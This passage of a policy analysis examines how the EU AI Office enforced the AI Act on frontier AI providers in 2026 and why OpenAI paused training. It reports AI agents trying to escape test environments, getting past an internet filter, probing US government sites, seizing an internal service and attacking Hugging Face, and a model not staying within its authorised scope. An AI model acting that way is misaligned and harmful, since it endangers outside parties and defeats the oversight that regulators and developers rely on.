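A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

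The Commission can also fine a provider for giving a false or incomplete answer, or for refusing access to a model. Accounts differ on what happens if the provider doesn't reply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, treats a refusal alone as a breach that the Commission can fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission must repeat the request before it can impose a fine.

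The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Even a fine that large may not deter a premature release. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn this company an extra €400 million, and that it sees a 20% chance of the maximum fine. On these invented figures, the expected fine is €120 million, so the company would still expect to profit from releasing early.

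An order to withdraw the model could cost the provider far more than a fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a fine. But withdrawal would also hurt every firm that had built a product on the model, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate. Cornelißen advises such firms to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate project risk and to rehearse switching to another.

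The Commission has at least publicly threatened enforcement. On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

The Commission has been more cautious about models under test. According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the rules apply to a model that escapes and affects the EU market, but not during the test itself. On this reading, the Commission could penalise a provider for an escape but might be unable to order better isolation beforehand if the model had never been released.

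### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests in late August, but sources disagree on the day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, and Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, may have seen the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* mentions.

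The number of recipients is also unclear. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone. Virkkunen later said the figures were about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, so "more than 30" was probably the total across both topics.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how providers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. According to Constantin, it also asked whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.
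- **Outside testing.** It asked how much access external evaluators get and what providers do with their recommendations. The AI Office enclosed guidance on how such an evaluation should work.
- **Use after release.** It asked how providers monitor a model once the public can use it.

Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

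The Commission did not at first say who had received the requests, and a report that Cornelißen cites suggested that they had mainly gone to companies outside its informal talks. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites but could not verify. If the report is correct, voluntary cooperation had not given the regulator what it needed, even from two signatories of the Code.

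On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies a second set of questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

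Virkkunen explained the new questions by telling reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Such a provider can answer every question honestly and still leave the regulator poorly informed.

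Virkkunen said formal investigations could follow the requests, and in November her staff were still analysing the first answers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter as an EU investigation, which is true in the everyday sense of the word.

### Can the AI Office check the answers?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other counts differ slightly. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives a total of 145 at the end of July, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which would enlarge the Office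 by about a quarter, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Whether 36 people are enough depends on how many models they examine. If ten companies each released four major models a year, the unit would have 40 Model Reports to check and nearly 11 months of one person's time for each. That is enough to read a report closely, question its claims and perhaps repeat a few tests. But the same people may also have to follow up incidents, and if the number of models above the computation threshold doubled, the time for each would halve. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, because a superficial check of every model would find little that the providers had not already disclosed.

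Skill may be a tighter limit than staff numbers. Virkkunen said in October that models had become so advanced that evaluating them took more and more expertise and time. The Office can draw on three outside sources of help:

- A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it on general-purpose models. European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that help to improve themselves.
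- A lead scientific adviser supports model testing.
- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

ENISA's work is the most direct check of the three, because its staff can try the models instead of reading about them. This access began voluntarily, when Anthropic offered ENISA an earlier Mythos model before the Commission had the power to demand access. That power matters most for companies that would not offer access themselves.

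### Complaints from customers and insiders

The Commission can also learn of problems from firms that build on a model. Under Article 89(2), a downstream provider can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties, including those on risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Suppose the software company in the bank's value chain finds that the model's documentation left out a serious limitation. To complain, it has to show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, set out its reasons, attach any evidence and email a signed form to the AI Office. Mondaq notes that a complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry, though it does not establish that the provider broke the law.

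The software company has to give its name to complain, so it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. The bank appears to have no equivalent channel, since it only uses the system. The AI Office's general complaints tool is open to anyone but doesn't cover the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55. The bank would have to persuade the software company to complain, or write to the Office informally.

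A separate tool lets people who work for or with a provider report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This tool is probably more useful than the downstream channel for incidents inside a laboratory. In May, for example, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were trying to leave their test environment, which the company's customers could not have known.

### What independent ratings can show

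People outside the Commission mostly have to judge providers by what they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this systematically and scored 13 companies on their disclosures in 2025.

Such a score is weak evidence of how safe a model is. IBM ranked first for openness but does not develop the most capable models, and a frontier developer could run excellent tests and keep the results private. The 2025 scores also predate the AI Act's duties, so they cannot show whether those duties changed anything. Repeating the same questions in later years would help, though companies might improve their documents faster than their safeguards.

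The Code's Model Reports would be a better basis for a rating, because they contain each company's case for accepting a risk. But signatories have to publish at most a summary, so only the AI Office can compare ten companies' justifications. It could publish an anonymous comparison of the tests and safety margins that companies use. This would reveal few trade secrets and show whether some companies set much easier limits than others.

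Tests by outsiders, such as SecureBio's test of Astra, are stronger evidence than ratings of documents. But OpenAI gave SecureBio access to Astra and published the result, so a rating based on such tests would cover only companies that cooperate.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

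The reasoning is that if a careful company stops while a less careful one continues, the public may face the same danger from a worse developer. But every company in a close race can use this argument. If two companies follow a policy like Anthropic's and neither is clearly ahead, neither has to pause, even if each judges its own new model too dangerous.

Measure 4.2 of the Code has no such exception. It lets a signatory proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable. If both companies have signed and the risks are unacceptable, both must stop or add safeguards. A rule that binds both can lead them to do what neither would do alone, as the safety floors do in Laufer and colleagues' game. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it has accepted a stricter rule than the one in its own policy for the models the Code covers.

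In practice, the difference may be smaller. Anthropic writes its own acceptance criteria, so it could accept a risk that a stricter company would not. It would have to justify this to the AI Office, which would be more awkward than rewriting a voluntary policy. The rule also depends on other companies following it. A company that hasn't signed the Code has no specific commitment under Measure 4.2, so the Commission would have to show that it had breached the more general duty in Article 55.

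According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

### Why did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI paused work several times in August and September 2026. *Path to Astra*, the company's account, covers the first pauses. The main accounts of the later pauses are the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (all September 2026).

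| Made public | Decision | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Two-week pause in training aimed at releases; the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August | The company was revising its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack |
| By 25 September | Pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got past an internet filter on 20 September; the Associated Press instead points to agents that had probed US government sites |
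| 28 September | No public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The reasons in the table concern incidents or test results, and none is a legal duty. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Both facts fit the explanation that the company was following its own safety policy.

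The law may still have influenced the delay, because Measure 4.2 of the Code would also require OpenAI to hold back a model whose risks were unacceptable. When a company's policy and its legal commitments call for the same action, observers cannot tell from the action alone which of them mattered. A company may also prefer to present a delay as its own choice.

The dates give some indication of whether the Commission prompted the pauses. OpenAI announced its August pause before the Commission sent its first requests, so those requests cannot have caused it, although the Commission already had its powers. The September pause came two weeks after the Commission publicly mentioned recalls, but only five days after an agent got past the internet filter, which is a more obvious trigger.

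Concern for reputation and pressure from governments may also explain the pauses. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and probed US government sites, and Virkkunen noted in November that several US states were investigating. OpenAI could have lost customers and goodwill if another incident had occurred soon after a release. These explanations are inferences from the circumstances, and the reported reasons do not confirm them.

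Other companies also slowed down. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Meta delayed its Muse model, and Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Meta did this without having signed the Code, but it is still subject to the AI Act, so its delay does not show what companies would do without any legal duty.

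The EU law's effect on paperwork is much clearer than its effect on model releases. Without it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no duty to report incidents to the AI Office, and companies could have ignored the Commission's questions. There is no comparable evidence yet that it has stopped a dangerous release.

The AI Office could investigate why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's Framework should state in advance which test results make a risk unacceptable. If the model crossed one of those limits, OpenAI was probably applying the process that the Code requires. If it crossed none, OpenAI shelved the model for another reason, and the limits may have been too loose.

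### Two criticisms of the regime

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the EU's most demanding duties for providers rest on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter. The three organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary.

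The critics are right that the Commission should start running its own evaluations, beginning with one or two models where the provider's answers leave the most doubt. It is reasonable to let companies draft the criteria, because they know their models best and a limit that legislators wrote in 2025 might already be useless. Companies also have to set their limits before they see the results, and the AI Office can reject their reasoning. But these points only weakly support letting companies assess their own models against those criteria, and in November the Commission was still trying to find out how many incidents there had been.

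The opposite criticism is that the duties slow down useful products. Help Net Security reports concern that stricter oversight will leave European companies further behind American and Chinese rivals. Assessments take time, outside evaluators are scarce, and a cautious provider may release a model late in Europe or not at all. A hospital or small software firm would then go without a better tool because of a risk that may never materialise.

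The EU does not require providers to get approval before releasing a model, and its full duties apply to only a few companies. American export controls caused the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, the interruption that hurt downstream firms most in 2026. OpenAI's delays followed its own incidents and test results.

Virkkunen replies that competition creates the opposite danger, because it pushes companies to sell products they have not tested enough. The Hugging Face attack supports her view, since OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding agents in control of an internal service. A longer pause would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, but it might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.
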